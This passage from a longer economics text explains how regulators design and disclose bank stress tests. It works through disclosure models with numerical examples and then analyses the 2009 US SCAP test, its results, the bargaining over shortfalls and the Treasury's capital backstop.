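Ding and colleagues give another argument for leniency. The regulator should risk passing a weak bank rather than failing a sound one, because markets are better at correcting the first mistake. A bank that passes can raise money and grow, so a speculator who discovers that it is weak can profit by selling its shares, and lenders can take the falling price as a warning. A bank that fails will probably stay small or shrink, so there is less to gain from discovering that it is sound. The argument applies only to banks whose shares are actively traded, which excludes many smaller banks.

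Banks also respond to the severity they expect. In Zeng and Shapiro's *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, the regulator chooses a tough or soft test according to how it expects banks to lend, and banks lend according to the test they expect. These expectations can be self-fulfilling and lead to too many bank failures or too little lending.

### Using several scenarios

Some differences between banks stay hidden however harsh the scenario is. Suppose that in a recession one bank loses 3 on mortgages and 1 on business loans, and another loses 1 on mortgages and 3 on business loans. Both lose 4 in total. If the recession is twice as deep, both lose 8, and their results on a test of total capital are still the same. In a scenario where only house prices fall, the first bank would lose 3 and the second 1.

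The Federal Reserve's main scenario follows the pattern of American recessions since the Second World War. Under a policy dating from 2013, the Fed first sets a path for unemployment and then chooses values for the other variables to match, though it may add risks that seem unusually high at the time. Inflation and interest rates normally fall in such recessions. A bank that would suffer most from rising rates may therefore look safe however severe the scenario is.

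There is some evidence that repeating one kind of scenario reveals less each time. According to Parlatore and Philippon, Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found that banks with high projected losses in the 2013 US test tended to have high losses again in the 2014 test, and that rankings were similar across the scenarios within each year. They concluded that regulators should try more varied scenarios, so that the same banks do not always come out worst. But some banks may be riskier than others in most recessions, in which case a predictable ranking would be correct. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, also called for variety in 2019, warning that tests that did not evolve risked "breeding complacency from both supervisors and banks", in remarks quoted at the start of Tarullo's *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024).

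Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024), in *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, replace the single scenario with a large set of simulated ones. Their model covers about 90 banks, which make up some 70% of the euro area's banking sector, and lets the banks and the economy affect each other. They draw shocks at random from patterns estimated on past data and calculate each bank's capital ratio in every simulated future, which gives a range of ratios with their probabilities. A regulator can then define severity by its effect on banks, for instance by selecting the few per cent of futures in which the banking system's capital is lowest, and look at what those futures have in common.

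Simulating scenarios with a model gives a better estimate of how likely each one is, which people who write a recession by hand usually cannot say. It also guards against what Aikman and colleagues call an "illusion of safety", when banks pass one scenario and nobody has examined a more dangerous one. But the simulated shocks come from past data, so although the model can recombine them in new ways, it may give too little weight to a kind of shock that has never happened.

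Parlatore and Philippon assume that each additional scenario makes a bank's answers to all of them less accurate, because its modellers have limited time. The regulator must also decide how to combine the results, which affects how severe the test is. Take the test described earlier that sound banks pass 90% of the time and weak ones 30%. If banks must pass three such scenarios, and errors in one are independent of errors in the others, only 73% of sound banks and 3% of weak ones will pass all three. For an investor who began 80% confident that a bank was sound, a pass now raises that confidence to 99% instead of 92%. A fail lowers it to 53% instead of 36%, because many more sound banks now fail. Requiring banks to pass all three scenarios therefore makes the test harsher but reduces the stigma of failing, much as in Orlov and colleagues' single test. In practice the effect would be weaker,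 because a bank uses many of the same models for every scenario and its errors would overlap.

A regulator can avoid this problem by running some scenarios only to learn from them. After several American banks failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios to its 2024 exercise, alongside the usual recession. Their results did not affect any bank's capital requirement. According to JD Supra's *Stress Test Results Keep Risk Management Capabilities in Focus*, two of them combined a funding squeeze with stagflation, in which prices rise quickly while the economy stagnates. Sarin and Schuermann (2025), in *Stressing the Stress Tests*, want the US programme to use several scenarios regularly and to test separately whether banks could keep their funding.

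## Whether to reveal more in a crisis or in calm times

Several economists have found that a regulator should reveal more about individual banks' stress test results in a crisis than in calm times. This fits the Bayesian persuasion example, in which identifying weak banks gets more banks funded only if investors would otherwise refuse to lend. But economists who make other assumptions about banks reach different conclusions, especially about calm times.

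### How information can destroy insurance

Too much information can harm banks by making it harder for them to insure themselves. Banks insure one another, for example by hedging against currency movements, but they will be reluctant to do so with a bank they know to be in distress. In Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, the economist Pierre Chaigneau compares this to fire insurance, which homeowners could not buy if everyone knew their houses would burn down next year. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

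Goldstein and Leitner build their model of disclosure on this effect. Each bank owns one asset. The regulator can forecast part of the asset's value, and luck determines the rest. A bank that ends up with cash of z receives

R(z) = z if z < 1, and R(z) = z + r if z ≥ 1,

so its payoff jumps by r when its cash reaches 1. The jump could represent a debt of 1 that the bank must repay to stay in business, a profitable project that needs 1 of the bank's own money, or a level of cash below which depositors run.

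Because of the jump, even a bank whose asset is worth 1.4 on average is at risk, since bad luck could leave it with 0.9. It can remove the risk by selling the asset to investors at its expected value. But if investors offer less than 1, the bank keeps the asset and hopes for good luck, because selling would make the shortfall certain.

Suppose in calm times half the banks have assets worth 0.8 on average and half have assets worth 1.4, and only the regulator knows which are which. Luck can add or subtract anything up to 0.8, with every amount equally likely. If the regulator publishes nothing, investors offer 1.1 for any bank's asset, and every bank sells and ends up with more than 1. If it publishes everything, the strong banks sell for 1.4, but investors offer the weak banks only 0.8, so the weak banks keep their assets. Five in eight of them then end up below 1. The strong banks gain 0.3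 each and the weak ones lose 0.3 each on average, so the only net effect of publishing is that 31% of all banks miss out on r.

In bad times, suppose half the banks have assets worth 0.5 and half have assets worth 1.2. The average is 0.85, less than the 1 that each bank needs, so if the regulator publishes nothing, no bank sells and even the strong ones depend on luck. If it publishes everything, the strong half can sell. But it can protect more banks by giving the same high score to every strong bank and some of the weak ones. Each strong bank has 0.2 more than it needs and each weak bank has 0.5 less, so the group's average stays at 1 if the regulator includes 40% of the weak banks (0.2 / 0.5). The table shows how many banks are then certain to have at least 1.

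| What the regulator publishes | Calm times (0.8 and 1.4) | Bad times (0.5 and 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Every bank's value | 50% | 50% |
| A high score for all strong banks and 40% of weak ones | 70% | 70% |

Goldstein and Leitner prove that the pattern holds generally. Disclosing nothing is an optimal policy when the average bank is at or above the critical level, and partial disclosure is the only optimal policy when the average is below it. Full disclosure is harmless only if every bank is above the level. They also note that the case for publishing in bad times depends on the jump. If banks simply disliked risk, as people do in ordinary models of insurance, disclosure could only destroy chances to share it.

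All this assumes that banks know no more about themselves than investors do. A strong bank that knows its own strength may refuse the average price. The least it will accept is its expected value minus r times its chance of ending up below 1, or 1, whichever is higher. In the calm example, a strong bank has an expected value of 1.4 and a 25% chance of ending up below 1. If r is 0.4, it will not sell for less than 1.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.3, so it turns down the average price of 1.1 and the market fails through adverse selection.

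The regulator must therefore disclose something even in calm times. It can give the high score to all the strong banks and one in five of the weak ones, which brings the group's average to exactly 1.3 and protects 60% of banks. If r were 1.2 or more, the strong banks would have so much to lose that they would accept 1.1, and disclosing nothing would work again. When strong banks differ in the lowest price they will accept, the regulator may need more than two grades. In some cases, each strong bank would refuse any price based on an average with weaker banks, so full disclosure is the only optimal policy.

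### When investors draw conclusions from silence

*Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2015) models a setting where the danger is a run and the regulator may know more than investors about both the whole system and each bank. An earlier draft (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2012) gives formulas that are easy to work through.

In the draft, investors can leave their money in a bank or withdraw it early. If a share l of them withdraw, the bank's return to the others falls by c × l. Investors can't be sure what the others will do, and in equilibrium they stay only if they expect the bank's return to be at least c / 2, enough to cover the loss if half of them withdrew.

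Suppose strong banks earn 10%, weak banks earn 2%, and c is 14 percentage points. Investors then stay with a bank only if they expect it to earn at least 7%. If the regulator publishes each bank's quality, they stay with the strong banks and run on the weak ones. If it publishes nothing, they expect every bank to earn 2 + 8p per cent, where p is the share of banks that are strong. They stay with every bank if p is at least 62.5% and run on every bank if it is lower. A regulator that wants to prevent runs should therefore publish each bank's quality only when p is below 62.5%.

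In 2010, Spain, whose banks were struggling to borrow, wanted to publish stress test results, while Germany, whose economy was stronger, was reluctant. The draft presents this as support for the model, but Germany could also have been reluctant because it feared what the tests would show about its own banks.

Suppose now that only the regulator knows p, and that investors think any value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the regulator could commit to publishing test results only when p is below 25%, investors would infer from its silence that p was between 25% and 100%. The average of that range is 62.5%, just high enough for them to stay. Averaged over good and bad times, runs would hit 22% of banks, compared with 43% when investors can see p.

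But a regulator that finds only 20% of banks strong has a reason to break its promise. If it publishes, investors run on the other 80%, but if it stays silent, they assume that at least 25% of banks are strong and run on none. Investors can foresee this, so they stop treating silence as good news. In the draft, the regulator cannot sustain any policy of selective silence in this example, so it always publishes. Runs then hit half of all banks on average, including weak banks that the regulator could have protected by staying silent in good times.

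When investors have fairly accurate information of their own about the economy, as the 2015 article assumes, the regulator still publishes in the worst conditions but stays silent in more cases than it would have chosen in advance. Investors therefore trust its silence less, and a run on the whole system becomes more likely. Bouvard and colleagues also find that if the regulator can credibly publish the share of strong banks without naming any, it does so after a moderate shock and identifies individual banks only after a severe one. Using a related model, Pereira (2021) finds in *Rollover risk and stress test credibility* that supervisors with little credibility cannot stop a systemic run by misreporting aggregate results, and have to release results for each bank.

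One remedy is to let an independent body decide whether to publish. Chaigneau compares the problem to the one central banks faced in the early 1980s, when they promised low inflation and were then tempted to cut interest rates. Independence from politicians made their promises believable. Another remedy is to commit in advance to always publishing or never publishing, whatever the state of the economy. If the regulator always publishes, runs are frequent but hit only weak banks, whereas if it never does, they are rarer but can hit every bank.

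### How banks and investors adapt

Goldstein and Leitner, like Bouvard and colleagues, take each bank's quality as given when they compare disclosure policies. In a preliminary draft, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, Dogra and Rhee (2017) let banks choose their investments knowing that a test is coming. A bank can make a standard investment, which pays off in one state of the economy, or a diversifying one, which pays off in the other. Investors want some of both so that they have income in both states. Bad banks also try to borrow for projects that never pay off. The regulator can recognize banks with standard investments but cannot tell diversifying banks from bad ones, perhaps because its models cover only one kind of crisis.

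In Dogra and Rhee's model, once banks have chosen their investments, publishing test results never reduces welfare, and it often helps by keeping money away from bad banks. But if banks expect that diversifying will make them fail the test, they will crowd into the standard investment, which leaves the economy more exposed if that investment fails. In the model, the regulator should therefore commit in advance to publish only when bad banks are very few or very many.

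The surprising part of this result is the advice to publish when there are few bad banks. Suppose the standard investment pays off 60% of the time, but 66 of 100 good banks have chosen it and only 34 have diversified. Investors would prefer a 60–40 split, so they place extra value on diversified banks. If there are no bad banks, every bank that fails the test has diversified and can borrow more cheaply than a bank that passes. With ten bad banks, 44 banks fail, and investors value the average bank that fails as much as one that passes. With more than ten, banks that fail pay more to borrow than banks that pass, so publishing the results discourages diversification. In general, the cut-off is g / p − 1 bad banks for each good one, where g is the share of good banks with standard investments and p is the current chance that those investments pay off.

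When bad banks are very common, lenders charge so much that diversifying banks would earn little even if the regulator published no stress test results. Publishing them then does less to discourage diversification, and it restores funding to the standard banks.

The argument applies only if a test fails a whole class of sound banks. Dogra and Rhee's main example of a faulty test instead passed two insolvent firms. Before 2008, a US regulator tested the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac against too mild a fall in house prices, using a model that predicted too few defaults. A test that passes unsound firms does not penalize firms for being different. Dogra and Rhee even find that passing some bad banks can be useful, because the banks that fail are then better on average and diversifying carries a smaller penalty.

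Investors adapt too, and often have their own information. *Persuading Large Investors* (Alonso and Zachariadis, 2021) studies a regulator that wants two large investors to rescue a bank that neither can save alone. If the investors start out pessimistic, the regulator's best test is one that only bad banks fail. If they are moderately optimistic, a pass should be convincing enough that both ignore their own research and invest. Full disclosure is best only if the regulator does not want private investors to rescue a bad bank.

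Good research by investors can force the regulator to make its test more informative. Suppose an investor is 60% confident that a bank is sound and needs to be 80% confident to invest. The investor then finds a warning sign that is three times as common at weak banks as at sound ones, which lowers that confidence to 33%. By Bayes' rule, a pass can raise it to 80% only if sound banks are at least eight times as likely to pass as weak ones. If the warning sign were nine times as common at weak banks, sound banks would have to be at least 24 times as likely to pass.

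The effect can also go the other way, because better-informed investors may react more or less strongly to public results. Alonso and Zachariadis find that better research has opposite effects on how informative a test the regulator runs, depending on whether investors were optimistic or pessimistic beforehand.

Alonso and Zachariadis take the investors' research as given, but publishing results may also change how much research people do. According to Heitz (2021), published results might attract analysts who think they can interpret them better than others, or discourage analysts whose own findings are no longer news. Supervisors have some reason to care, because they also learn about banks from share prices, which would be less informative if people did less research.

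### Where the models disagree

| Model | Calm times | Crisis | Important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Leitner | Publish nothing, if banks don't know their own strength | Give strong banks and some weak ones the same score | Every bank gains by reaching a fixed level of cash |
| Bouvard and colleagues | Publish nothing about individual banks | Publish every bank's quality | Every run destroys value |
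| Dogra and Rhee | Publish only if bad banks are very rare | Publish | Banks invest with the test in mind |
| Alonso and Zachariadis | Make a pass convincing | Make a fail conclusive | Investors have their own information |

In a crisis, Goldstein and Leitner recommend partial disclosure, while Bouvard and colleagues recommend full disclosure. They differ mainly because the regulator in Bouvard and colleagues' model of runs must publish everything or nothing. Suppose that 50 of the 100 banks in the earlier example are strong. Publishing everything causes runs on the other 50. If the regulator instead identified only 20 of the weak banks, 62.5% of the remaining 80 would be strong, and investors would stay with all 80. In their draft, Bouvard and colleagues accept that such a policy could do better when investors know how many banks are strong. But they object that when investors don't know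 this, a regulator with so much discretion would find it harder to keep its promises. The choice between full and partial disclosure in a crisis therefore depends largely on whether investors trust the regulator.

Goldstein and Leitner assume that the regulator follows its announced rule, but they suggest that it might not be tempted to break the rule if banks shared risk among themselves. If the regulator gave too many weak banks a high score, the banks sharing risk would not have enough money to honour their agreements, and they might all fail.

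The disagreement about calm times is deeper, because it depends on whether weak banks are worth saving. In the models of Goldstein and Leitner and of Bouvard and colleagues, a weak bank still does something useful, so silence that keeps it funded helps, whereas in Dogra and Rhee's model a bad bank only wastes its investors' money. Real banking systems contain both kinds of bank, and a regulator may not know which it is protecting by staying silent. Bouvard and colleagues acknowledge that if closing some weak banks were efficient, regulators would have another reason to publish in a crisis.

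### The case for publishing in calm times

The main argument for publishing in calm times is market discipline, the pressure investors put on a bank by charging it more, or refusing to lend, when it takes too much risk. The Federal Reserve gives this as one of its reasons for publishing stress test results. *True confessions* (Berlin, 2004) says that economists disagree about whether such pressure could replace much of the supervisors' work or only add to it, but that either way investors need good information about what a bank is doing.

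In the calm example, publishing nothing can do harm when banks choose their own quality. Suppose a bank could raise the value of its asset from 0.8 to 1.4 by spending 0.3 on better lending. If the regulator publishes nothing, investors offer 1.1 whether or not the bank spends the money, so it has no reason to spend it. If every bank reasons this way, all their assets are worth 0.8, the average falls below 1, and publishing nothing no longer protects any bank. If the regulator publishes every bank's value, a bank that spends 0.3 can sell for 1.4, which leaves it with 1.1 and ensures that it receives r. Spending is then worthwhile, because a bank that spends nothing has 0.8 on average and will probably miss out on r.

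Routine publication also weakens the signal that troubled Bouvard and colleagues. If a regulator publishes only when it is worried, investors will take publication as a warning. If it publishes every June, they learn nothing from publication itself, and they would notice at once if it stopped. The United States moved towards routine publication in stages. The Federal Reserve published results for each bank in 2009 but gave less detail in 2011, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should regulators reveal information about banks?* (2014). The Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, made the tests annual and required the Fed to publish results.

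Regular results are easier to interpret as well. An investor who sees a bank's projected losses for the first time in a crisis cannot tell whether they are unusual for that bank, or whether the regulator's past projections were any good. Ten years of results would help with both questions, provided that the scenarios and models stayed similar enough for the figures to be comparable.

Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in a March 2010 speech that revealing in normal times that some major banks needed capital "might be unnecessarily destabilizing". In *Should bank stress test results be public?*, Hennessey worried that a bank healthy enough to survive could suffer just from ranking near the bottom.

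These dangers depend on the condition of the weakest banks rather than the average one. If investors regard the required minimums as the critical level, and every bank clears them, as in the 2026 US test, the regulator can publish every bank's figures without cutting any of them off from funding. The decision is harder when the system is sound on average but a few banks are below the critical level, as in the calm example. Publishing their figures might start runs on those banks, but withholding them would let the banks' problems grow. Chaigneau advises regulators that identify weak banks to be ready to intervene, either with a credible plan for the banks to raise private capital or with government assurances to their creditors.

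## The 2009 US test and the money behind it

In 2009 the United States did something close to what Chaigneau advises. Regulators published stress test results for each of the 19 largest banking firms in the middle of a crisis, and the Treasury promised capital to any that could not raise enough from investors.

### American banks in early 2009

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Interventions in Response to Financial Turmoil*, American officials at first dealt with failing firms case by case, until the panic of September 2008 convinced them that they needed a broader approach. In October, Congress created a rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). By early June 2009 the Treasury had put $199 billion into 436 banks through its main capital programme, according to *Stress Testing and Shoring Up Bank Capital* (2009), a report by the Congressional Oversight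 Panel, which monitored the rescue for Congress. Citigroup and Bank of America each received another $20 billion, and the government agreed to guarantee $306 billion of Citigroup's loans and securities and $118 billion of Bank of America's.

Investors still doubted the banks. The 19 firms and the companies they had absorbed had already lost about $400 billion in the six quarters to the end of 2008, and nobody outside knew how much more they would lose. Yet all 19 had more capital than the rules required. The main official measure, Tier 1 capital, included both common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money that takes the first losses, and preferred shares, which the Treasury had been buying. At the end of 2008 Citigroup's Tier 1 capital was 11.9% of its risk-weighted assets, but its common equity was only 2.3%.

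On 10 February 2009 the Treasury announced a stress test, the SCAP, and an offer of new capital, the Capital Assistance Program. The test was compulsory for the 19 American bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets. Together they held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. They included the insurer MetLife and the car lender GMAC as well as the big commercial and investment banks.

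### How the regulators ran it

The regulators wrote two scenarios. The baseline was the average of three sets of professional forecasts from February, and the "more adverse" scenario was a longer and deeper recession.

| | Baseline, 2009 | Baseline, 2010 | More adverse, 2009 | More adverse, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
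| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The Federal Reserve said in its design paper, published on 24 April, that it did not intend the second scenario as a worst case. Based on forecasters' past errors, it estimated a roughly 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be as high as in that scenario.

Each firm estimated its own losses for 2009 and 2010. The regulators gave it a range of loss rates for each kind of loan, such as 7% to 8.5% for first mortgages and 18% to 20% for credit cards in the adverse scenario. A firm could go outside a range if it had evidence. More than 150 examiners, economists and other staff then checked the firms' estimates against their own. According to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, most of the 19 firms had at first concluded that they would need no more capital. The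 regulators decided that ten of the 19 needed more.

For loans, the firms counted losses from borrowers who would default, not declines in the loans' market value. The five firms with the largest trading books also had to apply the market shocks of late 2008 to those books. Every firm had to end 2010 with enough reserves to cover the loan losses it expected in 2011, and some bankers complained that this requirement amounted to a third year of stress.

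The test had two hurdle rates. At the end of 2010, after the adverse scenario's losses, a firm needed Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets and common equity of at least 4%. Nearly all the firms cleared the first, but ten missed the second, which used a stricter measure of capital.

### The results and the bargaining

On 7 May, the Federal Reserve published its estimate that the tested firms would lose $599 billion in the adverse scenario. Mortgages accounted for $186 billion of this, trading positions and failed trading partners for $99 billion, credit cards for $82 billion, business loans for $60 billion, commercial property for $53 billion, securities for $35 billion and everything else for $84 billion. The firms would lose 9.1% of their loans in two years, a higher rate than American commercial banks had suffered even in the 1930s.

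Bank of America had the largest final shortfall. A rough calculation starts with its $74.5 billion of common equity. Its projected losses were $136.6 billion, but it had already written off $13.3 billion of them when it bought other firms, and it would have $74.5 billion of income and reserves to set against the rest. That leaves $25.7 billion of common equity. The 4% hurdle required about $65.4 billion, so the bank was about $40 billion short. The Fed's figure was $46.5 billion because it also counted taxes, preferred dividends and assets that new accounting rules would soon bring onto the balance sheet. The Fed then credited the bank for deals and earnings since the end of 2008, which reduced the shortfall to $33.9 billion.

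The same credit cut the ten firms' combined shortfall from $185 billion to $74.6 billion. Most of the reduction came from Citigroup, which was about to exchange preferred shares for common ones. The exchange gave it far more common equity but no new money.

| Firm ($ billion) | Shortfall before credit | Final shortfall | Raised by 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 46.5 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
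| Wells Fargo | 17.3 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 6.7 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| Citigroup | 92.6 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Regions | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Morgan Stanley | 8.3 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| KeyCorp | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Fifth Third | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| PNC | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The firms had seen drafts of these figures and disputed them for two weeks. *Banks Won Concessions on Stress Tests* (Enrich, Fitzpatrick and Eckblad, 2009) reported that at least half the banks challenged the Fed's findings. Bank of America's draft shortfall was more than $50 billion and Citigroup's was about $35 billion. SunTrust found arithmetic errors in the Fed's work. Wells Fargo's chairman had publicly called the tests "asinine", and officials worried that the bank would sue.

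None of the concessions that Enrich and colleagues describe turned a fail into a pass. If weak banks had been able to argue their way through, a pass would mean little. PNC, which had expected to need no more capital, learned on the morning of publication that it was $600 million short. Much of the bargaining was also visible afterwards, because the Fed published each firm's shortfall before and after the credit for recent deals and earnings. The figures before the credit match the reported drafts for Wells Fargo and Fifth Third, but not for Bank of America, so part of the reduction in its shortfall doesn't appear in the published figures. The bank attributed the reduction to first-quarter results and regulators' mistakes.

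The choice of capital measure may have mattered more than the haggling. Many analysts had expected the Fed to use tangible common equity, which reflects unrealised losses. One of them, Gerard Cassidy of RBC Capital Markets, calculated that using it would have added more than $68 billion to the combined shortfall, nearly doubling it.

### The Capital Assistance Program

The ten firms had until 8 June to submit a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. A firm that doubted it could find private money could apply to the Treasury at once and put off taking the capital while it looked for investors. Geithner and colleagues normally limited Treasury capital to 2% of a firm's risk-weighted assets, though a firm could ask for more. For Bank of America, 2% was about $33 billion, almost its whole shortfall.

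The capital would be preferred shares that the firm could convert into common equity with its regulator's approval. *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises*, by Ross, Rhee and Metrick, sets out the terms. The shares paid the Treasury a 9% dividend and converted automatically after seven years if the firm had not redeemed or converted them. The conversion price was 10% below the firm's share price on 9 February 2009, the day before the announcement. A firm that took the money had to accept limits on executive pay, dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions.

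That fixed price made the offer most valuable to a bank whose shares kept falling. Suppose a bank's shares stood at $10 on 9 February and its conversion price was $9. It could then convert $900 million of Treasury money into 100 million common shares, whatever the later market price. If the market price fell to $3, raising the same sum from private investors would mean selling 300 million shares, leaving existing owners with a much smaller stake. If the price rose to $20, the bank could raise the money privately by selling only 45 million shares and avoid the Treasury's conditions.

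Bank shares rose, no firm applied, and the Treasury closed the programme on 9 November. On the same day the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten firms had met their targets. The ten had raised only about half of their new common equity, $39 billion, by selling new shares and similar securities. Conversions of preferred shares added $23 billion and sales of businesses and assets $9 billion, with smaller amounts from steps such as cutting dividends.

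GMAC was the only firm that could not raise enough capital privately. It lent to buyers and dealers of General Motors and Chrysler cars, and the Fed had set its target high in case both companies went bankrupt. They did, but GMAC lost less than the Fed had feared, and the Fed cut the target by $1.8 billion. GAO found that this was the only target the Fed lowered after publication, and that the Fed had not involved the two other regulators who helped to set the original one. On 30 December the Treasury gave GMAC the remaining $3.8 billion from a TARP programme for the car industry, rather than from the fund set up to cover such shortfalls.

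### Was the scenario too mild?

Many observers thought the adverse scenario was too mild as soon as the Fed published its method in April. Its unemployment rate for 2009 was only half a percentage point above the baseline, and the economy had worsened since February. The Fed acknowledged this in the design paper, but replied that forecasters still expected unemployment to average 9.3% in 2010, one point below the adverse scenario.

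Unemployment soon overtook the scenario, as GAO's figures show.

| Quarter | Unemployment in the adverse scenario | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2009 | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| Second, 2009 | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Third, 2009 | 9.3% | 9.8% |
| Fourth, 2009 | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| First, 2010 | 9.7% | 9.7% |

The actual rates look like readings from the last month of each quarter, which would slightly exaggerate the gap while unemployment was rising. Unemployment averaged 9.3% over 2009, higher than the 8.9% in the supposedly unlikely scenario. In 2010 it averaged 9.6%, below the scenario's 10.3%.

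In June 2009, the Congressional Oversight Panel recommended repeating the test if unemployment averaged more than 8.9% for the year. The rate had already reached 9.4% in May, and the year's average did exceed 8.9%, but the regulators did not repeat the test that year. Elliott (2009) had argued in March, in *Bank Capital and the Stress Tests*, that testing the banks against still more extreme conditions would not help.

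The other parts of the scenario turned out to be too pessimistic. House prices fell by about 2% in 2009, compared with 22% in the scenario, and output also did better than the regulators had assumed. Since mortgages were the largest source of projected losses, the smaller fall in house prices probably mattered more to the banks than half a point of unemployment.

The loss rates were also harsher than the scenario. Regulators projected loan losses above the Depression's peak, although unemployment in the scenario was around 10%, compared with 25% in the Depression. Some bankers and regulators told GAO that such losses would fit a worse economy than the scenario's, and nearly all the bankers GAO asked considered the loss rates a better guide to the test's severity than the economic assumptions. The SCAP was closer to the opposite of the small-bank example, in which a regulator turned a frightening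 scenario into an easy test.

Actual losses support this, with some reservations. GAO halved the two-year projections and compared them with the results for 2009. The 19 firms lost $141 billion on loans, against a projected $229 billion, and gained $57 billion on trading, against a projected loss of $50 billion. But losses do not arrive evenly. The share of the firms' loans that borrowers had stopped repaying properly nearly doubled during 2009, to 6.6%, so some losses were still to come. The low losses also don't prove that the regulators' models were strict, because the fall in house prices that the regulators had assumed did not happen. And one firm, GMAC, lost more on mortgages and commercial property in one year than the Fed had projected for two.

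The critics were right about unemployment, but the SCAP as a whole was a demanding test. Eric Talley and Johan Walden, two academics who reviewed it for the Congressional Oversight Panel, similarly judged the Fed's model conservative and reasonable. They complained, however, that outsiders had too little information to rerun it with other assumptions.

### Why investors may have believed it

American banks sold $63 billion of new common shares in the second quarter of 2009, up from $0.2 billion in the first. Investors had regained some confidence, and there are several good explanations.

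One is the detail the Fed published, which included each firm's estimated losses in eight categories. The estimates differed widely, and the Fed expected KeyCorp to lose 3.4% on its first mortgages and Wells Fargo 11.9%. An analyst who knew something about the two banks' customers could judge whether that was plausible. The Fed also said its loss estimates were about in the middle of those outside analysts had made. That would have made them easier to accept, but it also suggests that the total was not much of a surprise.

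Another is that more than half the firms failed. The fewer firms investors expect to pass, the more a pass can raise their confidence. If they had thought each firm had a 40% chance of being sound and expected nine of the 19 to pass, a pass could have raised that chance to as much as 84%. But the failures were mild. The regulators stressed that a shortfall did not mean a firm was insolvent, and six of the ten firms that failed needed $2.5 billion or less in extra capital.

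Investors may instead have been relying on the government. It already owned $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 firms, had offered more capital, and promised the day before the results to "stand firmly behind the banking system". Lenders who believed this promise had little reason to study loss rates. Ross and colleagues note that Moody's raised its ratings on the deposits and senior debt of the six largest banks because it expected the government to support them.

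The timing was lucky too. In the first quarter, many of the firms earned more than the adverse scenario allowed for, almost $20 billion more in total. The average cost of insuring the debt of 12 of the firms against default peaked for 2009 at about 6% a year at the start of March. It had fallen to about 4% by the beginning of May, before the results were published.

All these explanations predict that confidence would return in the spring of 2009. Telling them apart would require banks that had some of the advantages but not others, such as a bank with published losses but no government support, and none of the 19 fit that description. Smaller banks come closest, because they could apply to the Capital Assistance Program but did not take the test. At least 32 of the 51 banks that sold new shares in the second quarter were untested. These untested banks may have benefited from the recovery,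 from the Treasury's offer, or from good news about the large banks they dealt with. They are also a poor comparison for the 19, since few people thought the government would rescue a small bank at any cost.

The order of events doesn't settle the matter either. The cost of insuring the 12 firms' debt nearly doubled during February, even though the Treasury announced both the test and the capital that month. The promise of money may not have been enough without the results. But the economy was also getting worse, and some people GAO interviewed thought the nearly three-month wait for results had itself unsettled investors.

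No bank used the Capital Assistance Program, and there are several possible explanations. The Treasury took the lack of applications as a sign that the test and its other measures had worked. Ross and colleagues suggest that banks may have stayed away because the capital was expensive or because taking it would have looked like an admission of weakness. The promise of government capital may also have reassured private investors enough that no bank needed it.

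## Why a fiscal backstop makes a candid test affordable

Besides calming investors after the 2009 results came out, public money may have made officials willing to run a searching test in the first place. A government has less to fear from naming the banks that fail the test if it has a fiscal backstop, meaning public money committed in advance to recapitalise or guarantee them. *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) builds a model around this idea. The lemons are weak banks, after the American word for a bad used car.

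### Frozen lending and runs

Each bank in the model is strong or weak, depending on the assets it already holds, and only the bank knows which. Its depositors can withdraw 1 at any time or wait and receive more. (Deposits here include other short-term borrowing, such as loans from money market funds.) If the bank survives, it can make a new investment, for which it needs to borrow.

In the numbers that Faria-e-Castro and colleagues use for their examples, the investment costs 1.8. It pays 10.9 with a probability of 20% and otherwise nothing, so it returns 2.18 on average. A strong bank can repay its new lenders even if the investment fails, but a weak bank can repay them only if it succeeds. If z is the chance that a bank is strong, lenders break even when they charge

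1 / (z + 0.2 × (1 − z))

for every 1 they lend. At a z of 60%, that is 1.47. A strong bank will pay at most 2.18 / 1.8 = 1.21, because it always repays and would lose money on average at any higher rate. Strong banks therefore stop borrowing, and only weak ones are left in the market. To bring the strong banks back, lenders would have to believe that z was at least 78%.

A weak bank's assets are worth 0.9 if it keeps them but only 0.18 if it has to sell them in a hurry. If everyone else is withdrawing, a depositor who joins them gets 1 from a strong bank or 0.18 from a weak one, while a depositor who waits gets 1.6 from a strong bank or nothing from a weak one. Withdrawing is therefore better if z is below 23%. The model assumes that depositors run whenever a run is possible.

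Faria-e-Castro and colleagues give the two thresholds as 25% and 75%. Below 25%, a bank suffers a run and loses its investment. Between 25% and 75%, it keeps its deposits, but a strong bank does not invest. Above 75%, every bank invests.

The government sets the precision of its test by choosing how likely a strong bank is to get a good grade and how likely a weak bank is to get a bad one. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues use Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph method to show that only two policies are worth considering while lending is frozen.

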